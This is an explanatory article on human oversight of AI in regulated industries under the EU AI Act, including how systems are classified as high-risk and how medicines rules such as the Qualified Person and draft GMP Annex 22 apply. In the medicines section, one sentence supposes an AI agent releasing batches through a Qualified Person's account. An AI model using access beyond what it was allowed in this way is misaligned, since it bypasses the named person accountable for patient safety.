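# Human final say over AI output in regulated industry, and what the EU AI Act requires

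## What it means for a person to have the final say over AI output

Human oversight of artificial intelligence gives people the means and authority to check what an AI system produces, and to correct or stop it. In regulated industries such as chemicals, medicines, aviation and nuclear power, AI systems now recommend machine settings, flag defective products and draft engineering results, while a named person still answers for the outcome. Article 14 of the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), the European Union's main general law on the subject, sets the rule on human oversight for "high-risk" AI systems, the permitted systems that face the Act's strictest conditions. The rule does not apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, the high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for systems under the Act's Annex III, a list of sensitive uses, and on 2 August 2028 for those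 under Annex I, a list of product laws.

In a hypothetical chemical plant, an AI system monitors a vessel in which a reaction gives off heat. It reads the temperature, pressure and feed rate and recommends a new temperature setting every ten minutes, which a shift engineer accepts, changes or rejects. If a thermometer drifts and reads five degrees too low, the system recommends more heat for a vessel that is already hot enough. If the engineer accepts, the plant may only spoil a batch. In the worst case, the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling can remove it, the pressure climbs, and people nearby are in danger.

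In a second hypothetical plant, cameras photograph 300 filled medicine vials a minute, and an AI system sorts them into good and defective. If it passes a vial with a hairline crack or a glass particle, a patient may receive a contaminated injection. If it rejects good vials, the manufacturer throws away medicine that hospitals may need. A quality inspector is responsible for the line, but nobody can look closely at five vials a second.

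Having the final say in either plant involves two activities. In a *final decision*, a person accepts, changes or rejects an AI output, which determines whether it takes effect. *Result control* means checking the output against evidence, before or after someone uses it. The shift engineer makes a final decision by pressing "accept" and performs result control by comparing the reading with a second thermometer. Either can happen without the other. An engineer in a hurry can press "accept" without checking anything, and a laboratory can re-examine vials that left the factory a week ago.

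### Three arrangements

Companies can give the person one of three roles, which are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the person does nothing.

| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | Reactor | Vials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action (often "human-in-the-loop") | The output has no effect | The old setting stays until the engineer accepts a new one | No vial moves on until the inspector confirms the result |
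| Monitoring with intervention (often "human-on-the-loop") | The system carries on | The AI system changes the setting; the engineer watches and can step in | The AI system sorts the vials; the inspector watches the reject rate and can halt the line |
| Retrospective review | The output has already taken effect | An engineer goes through last week's settings | The inspector re-examines a sample from batches already on sale |

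Monitoring can look like required approval. Suppose the reactor system announces a new setting and applies it after 60 seconds unless the engineer objects. The engineer has a veto, but this is monitoring because the change takes effect if the engineer does nothing. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare a required approval to a gate that the process cannot pass without the person, and a veto to a switch that the person can use to stop a process that otherwise runs by itself.

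For Baum and Laux, the dividing line is whether the person can step in before the output takes effect. Elapsed time matters less, since the inspector can re-examine vials two days after filling and still keep a bad one from a patient if the batch is in the warehouse. One system can also combine arrangements. The reactor system might make changes of half a degree by itself and wait for approval of anything larger.

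### What Article 14 requires

The Act divides the work between two parties. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines the *provider* as the company or other body that builds an AI system, or commissions someone else to build it, and then supplies it to others or starts using it under its own name. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system under its authority, here the chemical plant or the vial manufacturer. The Act uses "operator" for the companies involved, including importers and distributors, though in a plant the word ordinarily means the person at the control desk. The *overseer* is the person the deployer assigns to oversee the system.

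*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the wording of Article 14. It clarified which systems count as safety-related. A system that only optimises performance or checks quality may fall outside the high-risk class if its failure would endanger nobody. We assume here, however, that the reactor system is high-risk.

Paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the system to be designed, with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. An alarm log that only the software supplier can read would not meet that standard, because the engineer on shift could not use it.

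Under paragraph 2, the purpose of human oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. This covers both normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a night shift running the recommender on a product it wasn't designed for. A spoiled batch that endangers no one falls outside this purpose, however much it costs the plant. The paragraph refers in particular to risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, gives a related warning that human oversight should complement a well-built system and cannot make up for a defective one.

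Under paragraph 3, oversight must be in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. A recommender whose suggestions the engineer types in by hand will usually need lighter measures than one that changes the setting itself. Oversight can use either or both of two kinds of measure. The provider builds the first kind into the product where technically feasible. For the reactor, this could be a hard limit of two degrees on any single change. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, a passage from the Act's explanatory preamble, describes constraints of this sort, which the system cannot override. It also calls for mechanisms that help the overseer decide "if, when and how to intervene". The provider identifies the second kind and leaves the deployer to carry it out, for example by instructing the plant to check a second thermometer before accepting any increase.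 In both cases, the provider has to work out the oversight before the plant switches the system on.

Paragraph 4 contains the most practical part of the article. The provider must deliver the system in a form that enables the overseer, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- (a) Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. The shift engineer needs to know, for instance, that the developers trained the model only on temperatures between 60 and 90 °C, and needs a display that shows when two thermometers disagree.
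- (b) Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The paragraph singles out systems that give people recommendations, and the reactor system is one of these. After six months of good advice, the engineer may stop looking at the trend chart before pressing "accept".
- (c) Interpret the output correctly. A recommendation of "82" is dangerous if the engineer takes it for the temperature of the reactor's contents and it refers to the heating jacket around them.
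- (d) Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output. The engineer can run a difficult start-up by hand, refuse a recommendation, or go back to the earlier setting.
- (e) Intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state, meaning a condition in which the stopped system no longer endangers anyone. For a hot reactor, switching off the AI software is not enough. An ordinary controller still has to keep the cooling running.

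Point (b) looks like the weakest of the five. It requires the provider to make awareness of automation bias possible, but an engineer can understand the bias and still press "accept" out of habit. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the provision as too narrow.

The European Commission's *Article 26* also places duties on deployers from the same 2027 and 2028 dates. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Deployers remain free to organise their own staff and resources to carry out the oversight measures the provider has indicated.

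### Approving and overseeing

Article 14 requires that a person be able to oversee the system effectively, but none of its five points requires the overseer to approve each output. A plant could comply through monitoring, approval or a mixture of the two, depending on the risk.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human confirmation before action in only one case, remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people at a distance by, for example, comparing their faces with a database. Under paragraph 5, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The two people may come from different organisations, and one of them may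 be the person using the system, according to the recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The double check applies "in addition" to the ordinary oversight measures, which is good evidence that the drafters deliberately chose not to require approval before action in general. Other laws may still require a signature for a particular product or decision.

Baum and Laux go further and argue that approving and overseeing are different roles. An approver is part of a process that produces nothing without them, while an overseer stands outside a process that would otherwise run by itself. By their definition, an overseer must be "systematically prepared" to monitor the process consciously and intervene where necessary, and must be in a position to do so, in order to reduce the risk substantially. Someone who has to click "approve" on every output, and does so without judgement, is an approver but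 not an overseer.

Two engineers might each spend an eight-hour shift overseeing an AI system for a reactor. One watches the system change the settings itself, finds nothing wrong and does not intervene. The other accepts 48 recommended settings without reading them. If all the settings happen to be sound, both shifts end equally well, but only the first engineer would have stopped a dangerous setting. A plant manager who sees only a long record of acceptances cannot tell whether the AI system is very good or the engineer has stopped paying attention.

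Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, between 2016 and 2019, a government system compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and issued debt notices where the figures differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but the EDPS recounts that many processed them without proper review, under targets that put volume ahead of accuracy. The EDPS concludes that when a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated. It advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to treat the system as if it acted alone. It also gives four conditions for effective oversight: a means of intervening, the information needed to judge the output, real freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role. Providing "accept" and "reject" buttons meets at most the first of these conditions.

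Spain's AI supervisory agency puts more weight on approval. In non-binding guidance, AESIA (2025) usually recommends that a person validate every action of a high-risk system, even when there are many of them, and advises against relying on checks afterwards. In one example, a doctor confirms or adjusts each dose an insulin pump proposes before the patient receives it, because a wrong dose can do harm that a later review cannot undo. This is a strong reason for approval, and it also applies to a reactor that could overheat.

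Part of the disagreement is over terminology, however. AESIA uses "human-on-the-loop" for oversight after an action, while Baum and Laux also use it for live monitoring by someone who can step in at once. The agency's objection to late checks therefore doesn't apply to an engineer watching the reactor in real time. AESIA also concedes that high volumes often make it impossible to approve every action. An inspector on the vial line who had to confirm each result would have a fifth of a second per vial, hardly enough to do more than click. The reactor produces one recommendation every ten minutes, which leaves time to review each one properly.

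At the reactor, then, the same engineer can both approve and oversee. Baum and Laux accept this but warn that a person who helps run a process may lose the critical distance needed to judge it. To reduce this risk, they propose that someone independent of the shift review patterns across many decisions, and that the system's designers make it show where the engineer's judgement departs from an independent benchmark.

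### The contrast with data protection law

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU data protection law that predates the AI Act, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them (reproduced in Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*). There are exceptions, for instance when the decision is necessary for a contract. The right does not cover reactor settings or vials because it concerns decisions about individuals, but it would be relevant if the chemical plant let software reject job applicants.

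As worded, Article 22 applies depending on whether a human took part in the decision. If a clerk clicked "yes" to every rejection, the rule would arguably not apply, because the processing would no longer be *solely* automated. The same clerk would fail the Article 14 standard, which requires that people can oversee a system *effectively*. Baum and Laux conclude that well-organised monitoring under Article 14 may protect people better than the formal human approval that Article 22 seems, at first sight, to require.

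In practice the gap is narrower, because regulators have read Article 22 more strictly than its wording suggests. In 2017 the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, issued draft guidance. IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR* reports that, under this guidance, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by having employees rubber-stamp automatically generated profiles, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* adds that the reviewer should assess all the relevant data. The EU's Court of Justice later held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

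A token click of approval is therefore a poor defence under either law. The laws differ more in who owes what, and when. Article 22 gives a person a right against an organisation that makes a decision about them. Article 14, once it applies, will require the provider to make effective oversight possible before the system reaches the plant, even if its outputs never concern an identifiable person.

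## Working out which AI Act rules apply to an industrial system

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, so anyone who wants to know what human oversight the Act will require has to classify the system first. Article 6 provides two routes into the high-risk class. One goes through products that already face EU safety law, such as pressure vessels and lifts. The other goes through the sensitive uses in Annex III, where critical infrastructure is the entry that matters for industrial control. (Software that ranks job applicants for the same plant would come in under a different entry.)

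The most detailed guidance is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which appeared on 19 May with several dozen worked examples. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft predates the final text of the Digital Omnibus, so parts of it explain wording that has since changed. The newsletter item *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026), from EU AI Regulation Decoded, gives the end of 2026 as the planned date for a final version. *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a page on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk site, still lists them as a draft awaiting formal adoption. A provider should check for a final version before basing a classification on any of the examples.

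### The test as a procedure

A provider can take the questions in this order, and so can a plant that wants to check a provider's answer:

1. Is it an AI system, and what does the provider intend it to do? A fixed rule that closes a valve at 95 °C infers nothing from its input, so it falls outside the Act.
2. Is it a safety component, either because of its purpose or because of what happens when it fails? (A system that is itself a listed product can skip this question.)
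3. Does it belong to a product under one of the laws in Annex I, and does that law call for third-party assessment of the product? If both answers are yes, the system is high-risk under Article 6(1).
4. Does that law appear in Section A or Section B of Annex I? Under Section A the Act's duties apply directly. Under Section B they reach the product only through its own law.
5. Is it a safety component in running critical infrastructure? If so, it is high-risk under Article 6(2), unless one of the exceptions in Article 6(3) applies.
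6. When did the first unit of this model reach the market or enter service? Older models may be exempt until their design changes significantly.

A "no" at step 3 doesn't end the test, because a system can still enter through step 5.

Much depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider sets through its instructions for use, technical documentation and sales material. The European Commission writes that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service will not help a provider whose examples or product positioning promote them.

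A plant that develops its own system and puts it into service is the provider from the start. A plant can also become the provider unintentionally by changing the purpose of a system it bought. Suppose the chemical plant buys software sold for cutting steam costs and connects it to the reactor's emergency cooling. If the new purpose makes the system high-risk, Article 25 gives the plant the provider's duties. Under the European Union's Omnibus, the original supplier must then share its technical documentation and the known limitations and failure modes, and provide access for testing. The supplier is exempt if it clearly specified that customers were not to change the software into a high-risk system. Engineers would do well to check the purchase contract for such a restriction before using the software for a new purpose.

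### Purpose and consequence

The amended Article 3(14) defines a safety component as a part of a product or AI system that "fulfils a safety function for that product or AI system", or that "endangers" people's health and safety, or property, if it fails or malfunctions. Both criteria were in the 2024 text. The Omnibus added that a part fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to "prevent or mitigate risks" to health and safety.

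The purpose branch depends on what the provider built the system to do. A gas leak detector qualifies even if it has never missed a leak. The consequence branch depends on how the system can harm people when it fails, regardless of how the provider markets it. The European Commission notes that evidence of purpose can be found in the instructions and promotional material, and evidence of consequence in the system's architecture and an analysis of how it can fail.

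The Commission gives the example of an AI system that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Saving energy is not a safety function, but the system is still a safety component if the appliance's design means that a fault in the AI could produce carbon monoxide, a fire or an explosion. A system that only schedules heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, because its failure would leave the family cold or with a larger bill.

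Legislators worried that the old definition of a safety component would cover too many systems. Recital 7 of the European Union's Omnibus excludes systems that serve *solely* for user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or the non-safety aspects of quality control. The new Article 6(1a) puts this exclusion into the operative text. Under Article 6(1b), however, a system whose failure would endanger health and safety counts as a safety component even if it serves only those purposes.

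A supplier's description of the reactor recommender as a tool for optimising yield wouldn't settle which rules apply, because a bad recommendation could heat a vessel that is already too hot. The Commission's idea of failure covers wrong outputs like this one, as well as missed detections, gradual drift, late responses and faults that start outside the system. Harm must be more than a theoretical possibility, and purely financial loss or inconvenience doesn't count.

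Article 3(14) covers property as well as people, but Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. If an optimiser's failure could wreck a compressor in an empty hall, the optimiser seems to meet the Article 3(14) definition, but Article 6(1b) may still leave it excluded. The difference could be loose drafting or a deliberate limit.

An independent safeguard, such as a pressure relief valve that would open first, may not be enough to show that the recommender's failure endangers nobody. For critical infrastructure, the Commission tells assessors to consider whether a backup could prevent the harm, but its draft on products contains no such instruction. If the valve has to open, that is also good evidence that the failure created a real danger.

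### Products under Annex I

Annex I lists laws rather than individual products. Section A contains the EU's standard product safety laws. Eleven remain there after the Omnibus, including those on lifts, pressure equipment, radio equipment, gas appliances, medical devices and equipment for explosive atmospheres. Section B contains laws for sectors with their own approval systems, such as civil aviation, railways and motor vehicles. It now also covers machinery.

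The AI system must be part of a listed product, and that product must also need a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body (usually a "notified body") checks the design, the production or both. Simple products often don't need one, because their manufacturers may check and declare compliance themselves.

Some laws let a manufacturer avoid assessment by an outside notified body by following harmonised standards, the European standards whose use creates a presumption of compliance. According to the European Commission, taking this option does not remove the AI system from the high-risk class. The Omnibus also confirms that the high-risk label does not by itself require a manufacturer to hire a notified body.

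Under the amended Article 43(3), a manufacturer may keep the self-assessment option only if it also applies harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover *all* the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. That standard alone cannot cover human oversight, accuracy and data quality, so manufacturers have little basis for self-assessment until more are published.

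A wireless temperature sensor might need outside assessment only because of the radio spectrum it uses. Under Article 6(1c), which the Omnibus added, that assessment no longer counts toward high-risk classification, because it has nothing to do with health and safety.

The Act's duties may become lighter for Section A products. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where a product law already gives equal or better protection, so that particular duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 can be limited. Article 14 is in that range, so a pressure equipment manufacturer might one day show effective oversight partly through pressure equipment law. The deployer's duties in Article 26 are outside the range.

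### What changed for machinery

Until July 2026, Section A covered machinery. A factory robot with an AI safety system would have been subject to all the high-risk rules, including Article 14 for its manufacturer and Article 26 for the factory using it. The Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation (Regulation 2023/1230) to Section B. The robot's AI safety system can still be high-risk under Article 6(1), but the Act's high-risk duties do not apply to it directly.

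These requirements are supposed to return through the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, that add AI requirements to that regulation and apply by 2 August 2028. The acts must reflect Section 2 of the AI Act's Chapter III, which includes human oversight. They must also reflect Article 17 on quality management, Article 19 on keeping logs, Article 72 on monitoring after sale and Article 73 on reporting serious incidents. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act.

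These articles all concern what the provider builds or does. The list omits Article 26, so a robot manufacturer will have to make oversight possible, but the delegated acts need not require the factory to assign that oversight to someone with the competence, training and authority to carry it out.

The European Union's legislators justify the move in recital 42 by arguing that applying both regulations "might lead to overlaps" and that the machinery sector needs a simpler framework. This is plausible for manufacturers, since two sets of risk assessments and technical files for one robot would cost money without obviously making anyone safer. But recital 37 of the same law describes the AI Act's requirements as complementing the product laws "without duplicating them", which makes the overlap look smaller. Overlap with the Machinery Regulation is also a poor reason for dropping the deployer's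 duties, because that regulation covers how machines are made and sold, not how factories staff them.

Workplace safety law fills part of the gap. The EU's framework directive on health and safety at work (Directive 89/391/EEC) requires employers to assess risks, consult workers about new technology, train them when new equipment arrives, and consider a worker's capabilities before assigning a task. The work equipment directive (Directive 2009/104/EC) requires employers to provide suitable equipment, train its users adequately, and have competent people inspect it where its safety depends on how it was installed. Both directives already apply through national law, so an employer installing an AI-equipped robot cell cannot wait until 2028 to train the people who work around it.

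These directives substitute fairly well for Article 26 on training, but less well on authority. They protect a worker who leaves a workstation when facing serious and imminent danger, but they don't give that worker the power to overrule a system. Neither directive requires the employer to assign anyone to watch an AI system's outputs, or to warn the system's provider when the outputs look wrong. The directives also protect only workers, whereas Article 26 is part of a law that protects anyone the system might harm. A factory that wants a real human check on its machinery will have to write these missing duties into its own procedures.

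Machinery inside critical infrastructure may fall under two classifications. For example, a safety system on a water utility's pumps might qualify both as part of a machine and as a safety component in the water supply. For Section A products, the Omnibus specifies which assessment procedure providers should follow in such a case, but it has no equivalent rule for Section B. Article 2(2) limits the Act's application for Section B systems "in accordance with Article 6(1)". On that wording, the second classification should bring the full duties back, but the legislators have not said so.

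### Critical infrastructure under Annex III

Point 2 of Annex III covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It does not list chemical production or medicines, so neither of our two plants falls into the high-risk class under this point.

The European Commission reads the entry even more narrowly, so that the system counts only if a Member State has identified the organisation using it as critical under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, an EU law on protecting essential services. The same pressure monitor could be high-risk at a large water company and unregulated at a small one. Since governments may keep these designations confidential, a supplier might not know which kind of customer it has. The Commission's solution is that suppliers can build to the high-risk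 standard anyway, and critical entities can demand compliance in their contracts without revealing their status. This may work, but it fits awkwardly with the Commission's insistence elsewhere that the provider classify the system before selling it.

The Commission excludes the nuclear-specific parts of a nuclear power plant from point 2. Those parts are covered by their own treaties and laws, though the plant's electrical components could be included. The Commission also interprets gas and electricity supply as excluding oil and hydrogen. Systems used only for cybersecurity are also outside point 2.

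The Commission then asks whether the system "directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure". It lists functions that can meet this test, including detecting dangerous situations or the need for maintenance, preventing a start-up under abnormal conditions, and triggering a safe stop. Systems that only inform, support or optimise do not qualify.

The first difficulty is in the examples for electricity, which the AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure* page repeats. One high-risk example is a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown. One example that is *not* high-risk is a system that detects anomalies in grid data so that a human operator can check them, since it only enriches the operator's decisions. Both systems find anomalies while the grid is running and leave the decision to a person.

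A reader can partly reconcile them by looking at what the operator does with the output. The high-risk example refers to critical functions, including shutdown, while a neighbouring low-risk example mentions using the results for future improvements. On that reading, the system is high-risk if the control room sheds load or begins a shutdown because of the alert, but not if engineers study the anomalies later to plan upgrades. This distinction is sensible, but the Commission hasn't drawn it clearly, and the phrase about human checking is misleading.

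An outage warning system is even harder to classify. The Commission places a system that warns the control room of an impending outage outside the class, reasoning that it is one precaution among several and takes no action itself. It adds that even a false warning creates no outage. That is true, but the system can also miss a real outage, and an operator who has learned to trust it may then do nothing. The Commission's own draft on products lists false negatives as a form of failure.

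There is a similar tension in how the Commission treats pipeline maintenance. Its list of safety functions includes detecting worn parts, if skipping the maintenance could directly put people at risk. Yet its example of a tool that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline is not high-risk, because the tool does not control safety functions and the existing safety systems keep working independently. This result seems right for a tool that adds to a fixed inspection schedule, but it would be much harder to defend if the pipeline company cancelled the schedule and inspected only where the tool predicted a need for maintenance.

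The Omnibus has since made the Commission's narrow approach harder to defend. Under Article 6(1b), any system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component, and the wording does not limit this to products. The draft excludes a forecasting tool for grid imbalances because the Commission sees no direct link between the tool and the potential harm, even though it says a malfunction can affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply. Where hospitals or home ventilators depend on that supply, the link may be direct enough. The Commission can still argue that an indirect contribution to an outage does not "endanger" anyone in the legal sense, but it can no longer rely on the tool's purpose alone.

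### Exceptions, and whether a human final say changes the class

Article 6(3) lets a provider take a system out of the high-risk class if the system does only one of four limited jobs: performing a narrow procedural task, improving the result of finished human work, detecting patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or preparing for an assessment that someone else will make. These exceptions apply only to Annex III systems, so they do not cover a safety component of a pressure vessel or a lift.

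At a water company, software that sorts maintenance reports by site would perform a narrow procedural task. Software that flags contradictions in an engineer's completed inspection report would improve finished work. But if the sorting software ranks maintenance reports by urgency, the European Commission would probably no longer treat its task as procedural, because a score or ranking shapes the assessment that follows. A provider also cannot split a high-risk system into modules and exempt them one by one, because modules that work together towards a high-risk purpose count as a single system.

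The provider decides for itself whether one of the four exceptions applies, documents its reasons before the system goes on the market and registers the system in an EU database. The exceptions will rarely apply to infrastructure, because a system that protects a power station or a water main does more than preparatory work. The Commission rules out all four for a fire alarm controller in a data centre.

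According to the Commission, human involvement "has no effect on the classification" of a system under Annex III, because it does not change what the system is for. A provider therefore cannot make a system low-risk just by adding a human approval step. The human role can help the provider only as evidence that the AI's own task is as limited as Article 6(3) requires. A specific recommendation on the case at hand influences the final decision too much to count as preparation for it, even if a person makes that decision.

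The Commission is discussing Annex III here, but its reasoning also applies to products. The test under Article 6(1) is based on the system's purpose and the consequences of its failure. A provider of the reactor recommender can't argue that its failure has no consequences on the grounds that the engineer would reject a dangerous setting. That argument is circular because it assumes a working human check in order to avoid the rules that make the check work. Article 14 exists because people do not reliably catch such errors unless the system helps them to.

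The electricity examples also matter in other industries. If "checked by the human operator" became a general reason for exemption, almost any recommender could qualify, and Article 14 would apply mainly to systems with no person in the loop. The draft's general rule is clearer than the examples and more consistent with the Act, so a careful provider should follow it.

### Six systems put through the test

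The reactor recommender can qualify as high-risk through pressure equipment law, in Section A, if it forms part of the reactor as a pressure product. The European Commission accepts that a component can be supplied separately, as an add-on, a software update or a remote service. Most pressure vessels above the lowest hazard level need outside assessment, and a wrong setting could endanger people. If the recommender is instead general plant software that belongs to no listed product, neither route applies, however dangerous a bad setting might be. Our assumption that it is high-risk therefore depends on how the supplier and the plant have put the system together.

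A vial inspection system can't rely on the exclusion for non-safety quality control, because a missed glass particle can injure a patient. It is still probably not high-risk, since Annex I does not include the laws on medicines. The inspection line may count as machinery, but machinery law assesses dangers from the machine, and a contaminated injection is a danger from the medicine. Even if machinery law did cover that danger, machinery is in Section B. Article 14 doesn't apply directly in either case, so the rules on who decides have to come from medicines law.

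The Commission gives the gas detector and the robot-cell camera as examples of a safety function. The detector triggers a shutdown when gas builds up, and the camera stops or slows a robot when a person comes near.

| System | Route | Safety component? | Likely result | Relevant date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor settings | Pressure equipment, Annex I Section A | Yes, by consequence | High-risk if part of a pressure product that needs third-party assessment; otherwise outside | 2 August 2028 |
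| Vial inspection | Machinery at most, Section B | Its failure can harm patients, but no listed product law fits | Probably outside; Article 14 does not apply directly either way | None under the Act's high-risk rules |
| Gas detector that commands shutdown | Equipment for explosive atmospheres, Section A | Yes, by purpose | High-risk if the equipment needs third-party assessment | 2 August 2028 |
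| Robot-cell vision stop | Machinery, Section B | Yes, by purpose | High-risk if the product needs third-party assessment; duties come through the Machinery Regulation, without Article 26 | Delegated acts due to apply by 2 August 2028 |
| Grid outage warning | Critical infrastructure, Annex III | Disputed | Outside on the Commission's draft; Article 6(1b) could bring it in | 2 December 2027 if high-risk |
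| Pipeline maintenance prediction | Critical infrastructure, Annex III | Usually not | Outside while independent safety systems and inspections remain | 2 December 2027 if high-risk |

A gas detector at a critical gas company could be high-risk both under Annex III and as a product. It would then follow the assessment procedure in its product law. The Annex III date, which is earlier, would seem to apply, because the system is high-risk under Annex III from that date regardless of its status as a product.

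### When the duties start, and which systems escape them

The high-risk duties will start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, instead of 2 August 2026, and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, instead of 2 August 2027. In the Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, EU legislators attribute the delay mainly to late standards and unprepared national authorities.

Many systems will remain exempt after those dates. Under Article 111(2), the Act does not apply to the operators of a high-risk system that was already on the market or in service before the relevant date, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. "Operators" includes deployers, so the exemption covers the plant's duties under Article 26 as well as the supplier's under Article 14.

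The exemption applies to the model rather than the individual unit. Under Recital 39, a supplier that has lawfully sold or put into service one unit may keep supplying others of the same type and model as long as the design stays the same. For example, if a supplier installs its first reactor recommender in March 2028 as part of a pressure product, an identical unit installed in another plant in 2030 is also exempt. A plant manager buying AI in 2030 therefore cannot assume that it comes with Article 14 oversight features, and would need to ask when the model first went on sale.

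What counts as a significant change is uncertain. A new colour scheme surely does not, while a version that applies settings itself, where the old one only recommended them, very probably does. Retraining on a year of fresh plant data is somewhere in between, and the Omnibus sets no threshold. A supplier may therefore put off a useful redesign, such as a better display of sensor disagreements, because the change could make an exempt product subject to the whole regime.

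Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. A privately owned chemical plant has no such deadline, so an unchanged recommender could run there indefinitely without coming under Article 14.

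## Who must decide under medicines, aviation, nuclear and engineering rules

If an AI system falls outside Article 14, a person may still have to decide before anyone can act on its output. Laws on medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors gave named people the final decision decades before the AI Act, and they apply whether the output comes from an engineer's spreadsheet or a neural network. These laws are already in force, whereas the Act's high-risk duties start only in December 2027 (Annex III) and August 2028 (Annex I). Most of these laws require the named person to decide but don't specify how to judge an AI output, and regulators are now trying to address this.

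### Medicines: the Qualified Person

Under Directive 2001/83/EC, the EU's main law on medicines for people, every manufacturer must have at least one *Qualified Person*, a scientist with a relevant degree and practical experience in making or testing medicines. Before a batch goes on sale, the Qualified Person certifies in a register that the company made and checked it in line with the law and the product's marketing authorisation. A plant manager's signature cannot replace this certification. The Qualified Person is responsible as well as the company, because Member States may suspend a Qualified Person who faces disciplinary proceedings for neglecting these duties.

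This is approval before action, because an uncertified batch stays in the warehouse. But the approval covers a whole batch, while the AI system on our vial line decides about each vial. At 300 vials a minute, the line fills 144,000 in an eight-hour shift, and one signature may cover all of them. The Qualified Person never sees the vials. Annex 16 of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), the detailed rules for medicine factories, allows the Qualified Person to rely on checks by trained colleagues and on the factory's quality system, but requires them to certify the batch personally.

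Annex 11 of the same guide covers computer systems. If a factory records certification electronically, the software must allow only Qualified Persons to certify a batch and must identify who did so. An AI agent that released batches through a Qualified Person's account would break this rule even if every batch were sound.

Medicines law is stricter than Article 14 about who decides and when. It deals much less with whether that person can understand an AI system's output, which a newer draft addresses.

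### What draft Annex 22 would allow

*Annex 22* is a six-page draft on AI in medicine factories. Inspectors working through the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote it with PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectorates. The consultation ran from July to 7 October 2025, according to GMP Publishing's *EU GMP Guide*.

The draft covers "critical" uses, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For these uses, it would allow only models that are *static*, meaning they don't keep learning while the factory uses them, and *deterministic*, meaning the same input always produces the same output. A neural network that sorts vials can meet both conditions, because its developers can fix its parameters after training, and it then gives the same result each time it receives the same photograph.

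Generative AI and large language models usually fail the second condition because they choose each word partly at random. PIC/S presents their exclusion from critical uses as following from the two conditions, but the draft also excludes them by name, so a language model configured to repeat its answers exactly would still be excluded even though the stated reason would no longer apply. A factory could use these models for non-critical work, such as drafting a training handout, if qualified staff took responsibility for checking that the output suits its purpose.

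For permitted models, the factory must describe the intended use in detail, including rare variations in the input, and an expert in the process must approve that description before testing begins. The test data must be independent of the training data. During testing, the system should record which features of the input led to each result, so that reviewers can see whether the model rejected a vial because of a crack or because of a reflection. The factory should consider having the model return "undecided" instead of a guess when its confidence is very low.

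Two clauses deal with human review where a model feeds into a person's decision and the factory has tested the model less thoroughly for that reason. Clause 3.3 requires the factory to write down the operator's responsibility and to monitor the operator's training and "consistent performance" as it would for any manual process. Clause 10.5 requires the factory to keep records and may also require it to review or test every output, depending on how critical the process is and how well the factory tested the model.

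The draft thus lets a factory provide less evidence about the model if it provides more about the person reviewing the output. In one respect this is more demanding than Article 14, which requires the provider to make oversight possible but doesn't require anyone to measure whether the overseer catches errors. It is also risky, because thorough testing shows a factory what kinds of mistakes a model makes, and a reviewer who has to compensate for thin testing may not know what to look for. This option isn't available on the vial line, where no one can review every output.

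### The industry's objections and the state of the draft

At an industry conference in April 2026, an EMA official said the main objection in the consultation was to the guidance banning particular technologies outright (Paris, 2026, *European GMP Regulations*). Many respondents preferred limits that depend on the intended use, how critical it is, and the controls around it. The inspectors had finished reviewing the comments by the time of the conference.

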